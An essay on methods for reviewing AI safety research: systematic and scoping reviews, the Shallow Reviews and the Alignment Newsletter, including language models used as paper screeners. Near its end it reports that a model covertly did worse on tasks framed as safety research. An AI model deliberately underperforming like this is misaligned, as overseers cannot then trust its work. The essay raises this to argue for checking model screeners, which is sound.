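Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to know which risks AI safety researchers address and which remedies they propose. They searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023. In outline, their search string was:

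(terms for AI or machine learning) AND (safe* OR robust* OR align*) AND (terms for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal)

The search returned 2,666 papers after duplicates were removed. The reviewers found another 117 by snowballing, which here meant following citations from 11 papers they considered highly influential. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as their motivation, or were too specific to one application to offer general lessons. That left 383 papers.

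The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail on corrupted pictures. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which included corrigibility (an AI system's tendency to accept correction) and the few papers on existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete remedies, and only a very small fraction explicitly discussed extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and that people should stop treating it as mainly about existential risk.

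A defender of expert reviews can object that whoever writes a search string already has a view of the field. The term "robust*" brings in much work on noisy data that many alignment researchers would consider marginal, so noise was likely to come first. The indexes also leave out most preprints and all the forums where researchers discuss existential risk most. The finding that few papers concern extinction therefore describes the peer-reviewed literature better than it describes alignment researchers' work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the missing forums and preprints as limitations.

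The objection is sound, but the critic can make it only because the search string is public. Anyone with access to the indexes could remove "robust*" and see whether noise still came first. An expert with the same broad idea of safety would have produced a similarly slanted list, and readers would have had no term to remove. *Whose Safety* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers, draws the boundary differently by putting work on reliability in a separate class, so that ordinary improvements don't count as safety. If the two studies disagree about the size of the field, readers can trace at least part of the disagreement to this rule.

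*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sequel to their earlier study, is probably the fullest systematic review of AI safety research from 2026. They compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of the two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they kept the 383 papers from their earlier study and collected 1,397 more by hand, from a list of 35 labs and from individual researchers. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk.

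This time the most common category in AI safety was misspecified systems, which includes poor modelling choices and faulty benchmarks. Two more years of research may explain some of the change, but almost four-fifths of the safety papers now came from the hand-collected set, so the choice of sources probably also mattered. Mesa-optimisation and self-improving AI appeared almost only in the safety papers, while both safety and ethics papers covered interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The wording of the two sets had also become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers, although AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

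The sequel relies on expert judgment more than the name "systematic review" suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to decide which labs do AI safety research, and they acknowledge that their choices may have biased the sample. They took many of the labs from earlier surveys, which may have had the same bias. Still, they name the labs and share the annotated dataset, so a critic who thinks they missed one can add its papers and count again.

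### Work that databases miss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts from the sequel too, because posts usually lack useful metadata. This exclusion leaves a serious gap in a field where an important idea may appear first, or only, on a forum.

An older project shows what happens when reviewers write rules that admit such work. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, listed research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organisations and to give later reviewers a base to build on. Their main inclusion criteria were these:

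- The challenge of making transformative AI go well must directly motivate the work, even if the author never mentions it. Riedel and Deibel excluded papers that someone would probably have written anyway.
- The work must have real content about safety and not only about what AI can do.
- The author must be writing for other researchers.
- The work must be minimally serious. It need not have gone through peer review, but blog posts had to be notable in the community.

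Riedel and Deibel tried to include nearly all conventional research since 2016 from 17 organisations that work at least partly on safety, which came to about 360 items. About 570 more came from earlier years, other organisations and the web. They called their coverage of blog posts haphazard and left posts out of most of their counts.

The exclusion affected the apparent trend. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical safety papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. When Riedel and Deibel counted papers from everyone, the total fell only from 92 to 82, and when they also included web posts, it rose from 125 to 161. Researchers may have moved from papers to posts, or the newest papers may not have reached the database yet. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop and warned readers not to conclude much from it.

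Private documents are harder still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the 17, had by then stopped publishing its research by default, so no public search would have found it. An expert with friends there might have known about the work, which is an advantage, but readers would have had to trust the expert's account.

A researcher soon objected to the rule about motivation, saying that the database included one paper on making image classifiers robust, with DeepMind co-authors, but left out another from the same year by the same first author, which had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The researcher thought the rule favoured organisations known for safety, since a reviewer judging motives may go by the name on the paper. Riedel defended the rule but added the missing papers, though he guessed he would remove them at the next review because their motivation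 was too near-term. The researcher replied that about half of the DeepMind papers would then have to go too, and Riedel agreed that he would drop most of them.

Riedel also admitted that, as a layman, he could not tell which papers were notable, and asked for expert collaborators. The rule needed an expert to apply it well, as defenders of expert judgment would expect. But because the rule was written down, an outsider could find an inconsistency and get it corrected in one comment thread. The project also helped experts. Another reader thanked Riedel and Deibel for listing relevant papers that the reader would probably have missed.

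### Counting papers and weighing them

Riedel and Deibel warned that the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations are "massive". Citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and the most cited papers in their database tended to be borderline cases with a wider audience. Paper counts are no better a guide to importance, because a minor variation on a known method counts as much as an idea that starts a new agenda. Learning that "noise and outliers" is the largest category tells a donor where researchers have published, but not whether another paper in that category would improve safety.

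In medicine, appraisal deals with part of this problem, since reviewers can give unreliable studies less weight. Alignment reviewers can do the same where researchers share tests. But even a flawless study may answer a question that doesn't matter, which is the problem Greenhalgh and colleagues found in the reviews of telehealth.

Critics of expert reviews have a better reply to the claim that alignment results cannot be pooled, which is that a scoping review doesn't depend on pooling. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh called their 2025 study a systematic review, but it was a scoping review, because they sorted papers by risk and remedy and did not average results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in evaluating language models, covers eight bodies of evidence whose benchmarks and threat models differ too much to average meaningfully. The reviewers still set eligibility criteria in advance,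 accepted only works in English from January 2018 to mid-June 2026, and read every study they kept.

A scoping review can also show where research is lacking. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI risks to people under 18, searched the leading venues in computer security, human–computer interaction and responsible AI. It kept 100 of 735 records and found very little in the security venues. An expert might have had the same impression, but the reviewers could say exactly where they had looked.

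This reply defeats the second premise of the expert camp's argument, that reviewers can't work by rule without a common outcome to measure. It also weakens the first premise, about the lack of agreed questions, since a scoping reviewer can choose a question, even an interpretive one, and state it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses a rubric drawn partly from anthropology and philosophy to examine what 94 alignment papers assume about human values.

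Better search strings only partly answer the third premise, that keyword searches miss work because the vocabulary is unsettled. But reviewers can search broadly and then judge each work by its meaning. The Cambridge research centre CSER does this for its bibliography on existential and global catastrophic risk. Its criteria require a publication to be about a risk of that size, with about 10 million deaths as the threshold for a catastrophe, but not to use the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* describes how 51 people assessed 10,001 publications for the bibliography, after which a neural network began to sort new ones for people to verify.

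Language models now make this kind of reading much faster. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* used a Claude model to assess 242 papers against its criteria. The model kept 70, and the reviewers found nothing useful when they checked the papers it had rejected. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of condensed papers, meant to let an AI system working on a specific problem pick out the ones worth reading. A reviewer who is short of time therefore has less excuse for relying on memory.

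However, a model's reasons for rejecting a paper can be as hard to check as an expert's. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) is a checklist of what reviewers should report when they use language models: whether a model's output could have changed which works they included, how far people verified that output, and who had final responsibility.

None of this weakens the fourth premise, that authors overrate their own ideas. A scoping reviewer reports what researchers have tried, but readers who want to know whether the work was good still need someone to judge it.

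## Searching by rule and choosing by judgment: the Shallow Reviews

A reviewer can gather candidates by written rules and rely on people to sort and interpret them. The rules should turn up work by strangers that an expert would not have remembered, and the expert should notice connections that a keyword search would miss. Gavin Leech and colleagues moved towards this combination over three editions of the Shallow Review, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They recorded enough about their methods for outsiders to see where the combination worked and where it didn't.

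### From one person's memory to 3,300 candidates

The only requirements for inclusion in 2023 were that Leech had heard of an agenda and that at least one person had recently been working on it. Leech doesn't go to parties, and thought this probably put the list a couple of months behind. Nobody else could have repeated the selection, because it depended on what Leech happened to have heard about. Leech did at least list possible conflicts of interest, including a burrito that a research centre had once paid for.

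Leech also warned that nobody, including the authors, had read all the material, and that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. Readers found several. One researcher's entry showed a grant of about $68,000, but the researcher had received no grant. One reader pointed out a misspelt name, and another was very surprised to find no mention of iterated amplification, the family of plans that includes the imitative amplification Hubinger assessed.

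The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, had five authors, who spent about an hour on each entry. They collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by readers' votes and novelty. They also searched conferences and arXiv, the main preprint server, for academic work that forum readers might not see. They had rules for gathering material but still had none for choosing it. They called their inclusion criterion "vibes", meaning whether a work seemed relevant to them.

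The search behind Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) was much wider. It covered the year to 30 November 2025, and the team described the procedure both in the post and in *Methodology*, a page on the review's website. In outline:

1. The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and every post filed under "AI" on LessWrong, a larger sister forum. They added links from four other people's collections, from conference pages and from a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter. This produced about 3,300 candidate links.
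2. A language model removed links that looked irrelevant and gave the others a provisional agenda. The team set this filter conservatively, to avoid losing relevant work.
3. People went through everything that the model had kept and classified it again.
4. The team divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent about two hours on each entry.
5. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. After editing and formatting it, the team asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew best.

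In both descriptions, about 700 links from the raw scrape made it into the review, which has about 800 in all. The team added many links by hand, which may explain the difference. The size of the raw scrape is less clear, since the team also puts it at "2000+" links. Depending on which figure is used, the team kept between a fifth and a third of the scraped links.

| Edition | How the team chose | Time per entry | Links |
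|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Leech had heard of it, and someone had recently worked on it | Not stated | About 200 |
| 2024 | It seemed relevant to the authors | About 1 hour | About 300 |
| 2025 | Search by keyword, author and forum, then a model's filter and a manual pass | About 2 hours | About 800 |

The team attributes the jump in 2025 to a harder search and to the field's growth, which they put at about 20% a year. If publications grew at that rate, growth would explain only about 60 of the 500 extra links, and most of the others would come from searching harder or from listing more of each group's output. This is the best evidence in the Shallow Reviews for searching by rule, since it suggests that informed people working mostly from memory had left out a great deal, but it doesn't show that what they left out was important. The 2025 entry on sparse coding, a way of breaking a network's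 activity into features, lists 44 outputs, and a newcomer may be no better off with all of them than with the best five.

Experts still shaped the search, because someone had to know that academics often write "steerability" where forum writers say "alignment", and draw up the list of 120 researchers. Searching by author is a sensible way to handle unsettled vocabulary, because it can find papers that avoid the field's usual terms. But it favours researchers who are already known, so it brings back some of the bias towards familiar people that a search is supposed to reduce.

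### What the team left to people

The team tried to get an AI model to update their taxonomy from the papers, but the results "weren't very good". They kept to a taxonomy based on the previous year's list, their own expertise and an early batch of papers, and split and merged agendas as they wrote. They also changed its main division, which in earlier editions was between understanding models and controlling them. The 2025 edition separates "black-box" methods, which work on a model's behaviour, from "white-box" methods, which look inside it.

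Other experts divide the field differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, groups debate and weak-to-strong generalisation under scalable oversight. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and in weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Arb Research gives each method its own entry. A donor who counted headings to see where the field was crowded would get different answers from the two taxonomies, though neither is wrong. The postdoc calls the 2025 taxonomy "likely biased" towards the areas they know best, which is probably true of every such taxonomy.

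Some of the team's judgments look like measurements when a website presents them as totals. The team took 13 core problems from a list by a researcher known as davidad and guessed which of them each agenda would help with if it succeeded. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 29 agendas address the danger that goals learned in training will not carry over to new situations, 26 address the danger that a superintelligent system could fool its supervisors, and six address corrigibility. None addresses the problem that a plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to verify.

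That zero may partly reflect where the reviewers looked, because the 2024 Shallow Review had described this problem as largely outside its scope. A funder who saw only the zero might conclude that the problem is neglected. The website calls the 13 problems "noncanonical" and says they reflect one particular view of the field. Someone with another view could sort the same 70 agendas and find different gaps.

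The guesses can also be wrong about a single agenda. The 2024 Shallow Review classed the work of Dovetail, an agent foundations group, as aimed at the worst case, a world in which AI systems commonly seek power and deceive people at the first opportunity. Alex Altair of Dovetail replied that it was "definitely not worst-case", asked for one of the problems listed as addressed by the group to be removed, and said it had two staff, where the review had estimated one to ten. The entry was changed accordingly. That an outsider's description needed three corrections gives some support to the commenters who wanted researchers to describe their own work, though researchers would be less reliable on whether that work is any good.

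Deciding that an agenda has ended takes judgment too. The team moves inactive agendas to a section called the "Graveyard" and separately lists active ones with no publications that year. In most cases, the team first asks the people involved whether it has missed something. This is useful because researchers seldom announce that they have given up, and a newcomer can waste months on an approach that others have dropped.

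People can disagree about whether an agenda is dead. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, lost its leaders in 2024, and the company reportedly dissolved it. One reader was surprised that the 2024 edition still showed the agenda as continuing under other names. A co-author replied that the team had gone but that others at OpenAI and elsewhere were carrying on similar work. The 2025 edition counts a set of projects as an agenda if they share methods, aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The reader and the co-author could therefore both be right, since Superalignment's aims had arguably outlasted the team.

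### Opinions in a separate essay

Leech's general opinions about the year appear in a separate editorial, *AI in 2025* (2025), labelled "subjective impressions". The separation seems partly accidental, since the editorial started as a short summary and grew to 6,000 words. It is still useful, because readers who think Leech is too sceptical about recent progress in AI can ignore the editorial and keep the list, which would be harder if every entry included a verdict.

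The editorial contains the kind of interpretation that defenders of expert judgment want. Leech argues that the year's great discovery in safety was that bad behaviours are correlated in current models, a finding that came from work on emergent misalignment. Leech considers this good news on balance, because developers may be able to push all the behaviours in the other direction at once. No search string would have picked out that finding from 800 links. Leech used to consider "character training", which shapes a model's personality, separate from alignment training and less important, but reports a change of mind.

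Near the end, Leech lists cruxes for the following year and attaches a public prediction market to most of them. One is whether reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also makes models better at tasks without them. This goes further than most opinionated reviewers do, because readers can later see how the questions turned out. Leech also wanted to give a number for whether the year had left the world safer overall, the question donors might care about most, but couldn't.

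The list still contains some opinion. The team writes that Chinese AI companies "often don't attempt to be safe", a contestable claim about a whole country's industry. They also choose which criticisms of an agenda to link. In 2024 a reader asked them to remove a critique of "guaranteed safe AI", an attempt to prove that a system's outputs meet a formal specification, saying that the critic had expressed doubts without giving reasons. The team kept the critique and added a footnote recording the objection.

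Two hours per entry, or about 140 hours for 70 agendas, isn't long enough to judge much. The opinionated survey that one commenter proposed in 2023 might need 100 hours per agenda, or 7,000 hours in all, which is more than three years of full-time work. The team call the review shallow partly because they spend so little time on each entry, and partly because they are specialists in almost none of the subjects. Searching by rule and choosing by judgment therefore works here as a way to map the field, but readers still have to look elsewhere for a careful assessment of any one agenda.

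The people the team thanks for helping with the checking include Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose own agenda has an entry. Such researchers are well placed to notice a missing paper, but less so to judge whether criticisms of their own work are fair.

### Three papers that did not exist

The most serious known error in the 2025 edition was in the entry on AE Studio, a company that prototypes overlooked ideas in alignment. A commenter from the company pointed out that the three papers listed as its output had made-up titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The links led to real work with different titles. The entry also listed a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a placeholder link containing the words "example-critique".

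The commenter concluded that a language model had produced the titles and that nobody had caught them in review. This is very probably right, as a person is unlikely to invent a placeholder address. The team had used models to extract details and do the final formatting, gave them one simple task at a time, and wrote that they had watched the results closely. Ten friends had read a draft, and the team had approached 50 researchers for further checks. The titles may have been added after most of these people had looked.

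Arb Research corrected the entry. The post now lists three real papers, including one on training models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, as does the website's version, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*. The invented critique is gone, and neither version lists any criticism of AE Studio's approach. The review team admits that technical critiques are rare and that its coverage of them is probably "severely lacking", so the lack of criticism is weak evidence of how good the approach is.

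The 2023 mistakes were the kind any busy person makes, and the people concerned could recognise them at once. Made-up titles are harder to notice because they sound right. According to the commenter, these titles captured real themes of AE Studio's work, so a reviewer who knew the field but not the company's papers had no reason to be suspicious. The commenter didn't know how many other entries had the same problem.

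A simple program could have caught all four errors by opening each link and comparing the title on the page with the title in the list. It could also have found smaller slips. The entry on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, counts 57 outputs but includes two of them twice. The team credits a paper on auditing agents to Sam Marks and colleagues in one entry and to Trenton Bricken and colleagues in another. These checks need no research taste, and a team that uses models to process 3,300 links should run them before asking experts to read 80 pages.

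Corrections from readers can also get lost between editions. In 2023 a reader pointed out that a comment by Nate Soares, listed as a critique of one safety plan, was a summary of the plan, and that Soares had said so in the comment. The 2024 edition listed the comment as a critique again, under a different heading, and the reader had to post the correction again.

### Work that the search could not reach

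The team tried to include early-stage work but admits that it mostly failed, capturing "legible work on legible problems" instead. A better search string would not have helped much, because ideas discussed in private documents and chat groups have no abstract to search, and early-stage ideas may not have a settled name. Listing work by agenda makes this worse because, as the 2024 review noted, it leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto.

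The reviews may even have become worse in this respect as they became more systematic. For the 2023 edition, Leech used private correspondence where possible, but the two later editions relied only on public information. Readers can check public sources more easily, but relying only on them leaves out unpublished results, even those known to half the field.

The reviews can omit even well-known public work. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might acquire social instincts, had an entry in 2023 but none in 2024 until he mentioned it in the comments and the team restored the section. Researchers outside the forums would be less likely to notice they were missing. One commenter on the 2023 edition thought that most alignment work with lasting impact was happening under other labels, such as control theory, and that people would recognise the connection only later. If so, searching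 for "AI alignment" or relying on an alignment expert's memory would miss most of it now. The 2025 team tells readers not to treat an omission as strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant.

### Language models as screeners

In 2025, language models let the team process thousands of links, but they systematically missed many things, so the team added the full manual pass. Power users call this tendency to skip parts of a long task "LLM laziness", though the team knew of no proper study of it.

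That pass covered only the links the model had kept. If the filter rejected a relevant paper, nobody would have seen it again unless someone happened to add it by hand. The team published the 3,300 candidates and the code, so an outsider can look through the rejects, which isn't possible when an expert picks papers from memory. Another team, which reviewed safety research in low-resource languages, also checked its model's rejects itself.

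A team with less time could check a random sample of the links a model rejects. If the model rejects 2,500 links and people read 300 of them without finding a relevant one, the true share of mistakes is probably below 1%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ 300. That would mean at most about 25 relevant works are missing. Today's models are considerably better than those of autumn 2025, so the omissions that annoyed the team may now be rarer, and a sample like this would show whether they are.

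Several language models can also check one another. *Cutting Through the Clutter* (Joos, Keim and Fischer, 2025) describes a system for systematic reviews in which a keyword search gathers far too many papers and several models then vote on whether to include each one. The models give a reason for each vote, and a person supervises the result.

Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. If each of three models wrongly rejects one relevant paper in ten, their mistakes are unrelated, and a paper drops out only when all three reject it, the reviewers lose one relevant paper in a thousand:

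0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But models trained on similar text probably misjudge many of the same papers, particularly those with unusual vocabulary. If all three always made the same mistakes, the reviewers would still lose one paper in ten, and those could well be the papers they most needed help with.

Another reason for checking is specific to this subject. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model, without saying so, did worse work on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

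### Annual or continuous

The 2024 and 2025 editions came out in December, so a 2026 edition would be due in the same month, though it might take another form. After the 2024 edition, one reader asked for a "living document" in which researchers could propose changes to their own entries and everyone could see the history. After the 2025 edition, one of the team wrote in a comment that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual". The team also expects the field to eventually outgrow a list compiled by hand, even with help from language models.

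Related projects have tried both approaches. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which maps unsolved problems in how companies and regulators handle the risks of advanced AI, comes with a "living online repository". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a dated document whose named contributors set out research priorities and don't try to record every paper.

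A continuously updated Shallow Review would suit the tasks that follow rules, since a program can search arXiv every night and check every link. The two hours a person spends on each entry are harder to spread over a year, and sixty outside experts won't reread a document every time it changes. New papers would appear under headings that nobody had reconsidered for months, beside criticisms of older work. Readers could allow for this if each entry showed when a person had last checked it and which parts a model had added since.

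## What the Alignment Newsletter shows about selection by one expert

Rohin Shah made nearly all the choices for the Alignment Newsletter himself, whereas several people made the judgments behind the later Shallow Reviews. He also wrote more openly than most reviewers do about how he made those choices.

Shah was a PhD student at Berkeley when someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) suggested that its members take turns finding new papers for one another. He already collected papers for his own use, so he offered to do the whole job. After almost two months of trial issues inside CHAI, he sent the first public issue to himself and one test reader on 9 April 2018. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) ran to 173 issues. Robert Miles recorded it as the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, and the episode for the last issue came out in July 2022. By then Shah was working at DeepMind.

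### How Shah put an issue together

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah lists his sources as other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for finding new papers. Twitter had begun to show him more controversy and less academic work, and Arxiv Sanity had almost stopped working for him, though he didn't know why. So software that neither Shah nor his readers could inspect did some of the selection before he saw anything.

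Shah thought he could tell fairly accurately in about five minutes whether he wanted to include an article. He must have meant by his own standards, since nobody else was choosing from the same articles. By the standards he described in 2021, an article had to contain an idea that was new to the newsletter, offer decent evidence for it, and plausibly help an alignment researcher. Because he wanted novelty, he would usually skip a replication unless he had doubted the original result. This is a real drawback if replications are as rare in alignment as Navaie's pilot study suggests.

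He chose the highlights at the top of each issue differently, by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading them. A paper full of practical tips on training models with human feedback might be very important and still not be highlighted, because many alignment researchers don't train models that way.

All the entries went into a public spreadsheet, and a script turned the new rows into a weekly email. Shah told readers to think of him mainly as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet. They could search it before deciding whether to read a paper, or use it to start a literature review.

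In the first year, each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five from contributors Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. Shah himself spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter that year, about five times what the Shallow Review team spent on its entries in 2025. He would have spent roughly half of his time reading and summarising papers anyway.

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019. Shah estimated that researchers in AI safety and strategy could account for only 100 to 200 of them. To find out who the others were, he picked 25 subscribers at random, but he found it very hard to tell why the ones he didn't already know had subscribed. The newsletter grew to 2,443 subscribers in 2021 and had more than 2,600 by May 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Alignment Newsletter*.

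### What the opinions added

Shah's summary of an article reported things that its authors would agree with, and he gave his own views in a separate opinion. He believed that many papers are written more to look impressive than to convey facts. Even honest authors choose to write up ideas they think are important, so what they publish leans towards the positive. A researcher not involved in the work could help readers judge its importance.

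One entry from 2021 covers a robotics paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues. The summary starts with a robot that passes a person on the right. If we want it to pass on the left but can only change its path a little at a time, we can't get it there without going through paths where it crashes into the person. Cao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can fail in the same way because it changes the model's parameters in small steps. They first train the robot in a simulation without the penalty for crashing, then gradually bring the penalty back. In their experiments, this made fine-tuning much faster than other methods did.

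In the opinion, Shah points out that this argument assumes a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the robot's path. He finds this plausible for small networks but less so for large ones trained on varied data. A large network might evaluate both sides and then select one, so a tiny change in the parameters could switch the selection from right to left. Readers who work with large models learn that the result may not apply to them, which they could not have learned from the summary. Shah had no experiment to support this conjecture.

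The same issue summarizes a paper that Shah co-wrote. He discloses this and calls the results promising, but gives no opinion. Two of the other four summaries in the issue also have no opinion. In 2019, Shah had worried that his own posts lacked a fresh perspective, and he saw no easy solution.

Readers seem to have valued the summaries slightly more than the opinions. In a 2021 survey with 66 responses, they gave the newsletter as a whole an average of 4.47 out of 5, the ordinary summaries 4.27 and the opinions 3.95. When they explained what they got from it, most said it helped them keep up with the field, especially with work that wasn't on the Alignment Forum. People who worked in the field were more likely to respond than the typical subscriber, so the survey is weak evidence about the other two thousand or so subscribers. Still, it gives only modest support to the premise that readers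 need reviewers to provide an outsider's opinion.

### How the coverage narrowed

Shah had worked in AI safety for about six months when he started the newsletter. He found everything confusing, and his views changed wildly every couple of months. He tried to cover most of the good work in a small set of subfields. His views settled soon after the first retrospective. When he looked back again in April 2021, he was summarising fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, although researchers were publishing more. He now chose articles "in part based on how much they agree with" his own understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would probably pick quite a different set, and warned that the newsletter had become a worse guide to what the field was doing.

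Shah therefore covered the widest range of papers when he knew least about alignment. A newcomer has good reason to cover nearly everything, because he hasn't yet learned what an expert would skip. If Shah's understanding of alignment was right, the later issues saved readers from many papers that didn't matter. If it was wrong somewhere, he was most likely to skip the very papers most likely to reveal the mistake, and five minutes with each would seldom have changed his mind.

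About a month after the narrowing, Shah wrote that he still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment. He relied on quick intuition mostly for the much larger body of work that was merely relevant to it.

Shah had also tried sharing the work. In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slipped to once every two weeks, so he advertised for contributors and took on six more, which made it weekly again. By 2021 more than half of his contributors had stopped writing summaries. Shah thought the experiment had succeeded but chose not to recruit again, because he now wanted to write a newsletter about his own views.

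Shah told readers in 2021 not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. This applied even to readers who deferred to him completely, because he often misjudged a paper's importance by the standards of his own understanding of the field. When he felt lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. In 2019 he had estimated the chance of this at about 90%.

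That figure is in tension with Shah's reason for including opinions. He wanted an outsider's view because authors overrate their own ideas, yet he expected them to persuade him to think better of their work. He explained that authors know more about why an approach might succeed than they put in the paper, which is probably part of the reason. But authors are also good at arguing for their work, and a reviewer hears from only some of them. Fabien, in *Fabien's Shortform*, warns that a list of favourite safety papers from 2025 is biased partly towards people who "had time to argue" for the importance of their work.

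Whatever the cause, someone who expects a conversation to improve their opinion of a paper has reason to raise that opinion already, unless the occasional bad conversation lowers it a lot. Readers who knew about the 90% could correct for this by treating a lukewarm opinion as slightly more favorable than it sounded.

### What readers could not see

Other gaps were harder to correct for. In 2019 Shah wrote that he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. He later narrowed this gap by devoting whole issues to two theories of this kind, but a subscriber in 2019 couldn't tell which papers were missing. Shah advised one reader to check a yearly literature review as well, since it might list an agent foundations paper that he had not summarised.

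Shah also avoided strong criticism because he expected his criticisms to be too harsh or to rest on a misunderstanding, thought the newsletter probably shaped the views of many people in the field, and didn't want to alienate anyone. He made his stronger objections on the Alignment Forum, in private, or in a separate edition of the newsletter for CHAI. The script that produced the emails removed strong critiques from the public edition. As a result, only Shah's colleagues could read some of the written judgments that a donor or newcomer would most have wanted. A subscriber who read a mild reservation could not tell whether Shah had only mild doubts or had put the serious ones elsewhere. Shah admitted that holding back made him more likely to give false impressions.

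Even the summaries involved some hidden judgment. If Shah thought a claim in a paper was wrong, he usually left it out, unless it was central to the paper. This probably made the summaries more accurate about the subject but less faithful to what the authors had said. As a safeguard, he often showed authors their entries before publication. The authors were usually happy overall but had a few specific complaints.

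Readers seldom told Shah that he had got something wrong. In the first year, apart from one colleague at CHAI, he received a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. On LessWrong, 34 of the first 52 issues have no comments, though the share fell to about two-fifths among later issues. Shah knew of very few mistakes, and he attributed this mainly to the lack of feedback. One reader suggested that Shah's restraint was partly responsible for the lack of feedback, since people feel less urgency to correct a mild opinion. Readers did object when he made a bolder claim. In 2020 he wrote that recurrent neural networks can encode any computation, and someone replied that this fails if the network stores its numbers with finite precision, as real ones do.

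### The risk of spreading one person's mistakes

The harm Shah worried about most was an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because people copy one another's conclusions without each weighing the evidence. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so if they all picked up a belief from it, each might become too confident on seeing that the others held it.

He thought the risk was small. Each issue contained so much that readers were unlikely to absorb any one idea unless he repeated it often. He had most often repeated his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, yet plenty of researchers still accepted that picture. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole outlook just because their colleagues had.

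One reader agreed and pointed out that the newsletter clearly marked Shah's opinions as his own. Shah replied that people often believe journalists uncritically and that he worried mainly about researchers reading outside their own areas. The reader suggested having two contributors write different opinions on the same paper.

In 2020 Shah and another contributor, Nicholas, both commented on David Roodman's study of economic growth since 10,000 BCE. Growth has sped up so much over that period that extending the curve gives infinite output by about 2047. Shah concluded that explosive growth was plausible, though it would hit some limit. Nicholas noted that ordinary exponential growth fits the past 70 years quite well, and he didn't know which pattern was the better guide to the future. Anyone who read only Shah's opinion could have missed that doubt.

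Shah's reasons for not worrying apply to the beliefs he stated, but not to the papers he left out, which readers couldn't argue about. In 2019 one reader wrote that they didn't know how they would find all the new papers and posts if the newsletter disappeared. If many people relied on it this way, much of the field could have missed a paper that Shah rejected after five minutes.

It is hard to tell how often this happened. Shah planned to keep adding links to the spreadsheet for papers he had no time to summarise, and early issues also carried such links until he noticed that hardly anyone clicked on them. But a bare link doesn't show whether he had rejected a paper or never got round to it. Because he was candid, readers could judge roughly how far to discount his choices, and in which direction, but not what they were missing. Adding a column for rejected papers, with a few words of explanation,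 would have taken him perhaps a minute per paper on top of the five he had already spent.

### Newsletters in 2025 and 2026

Johannes Gasteiger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roughly monthly newsletter that he describes as covering the best research on frontier models and as "Obviously, subjective." He mainly covers machine-learning papers. At first he left out forum posts, explaining in a 2024 issue that he wanted to help forum readers who might otherwise miss research from elsewhere.

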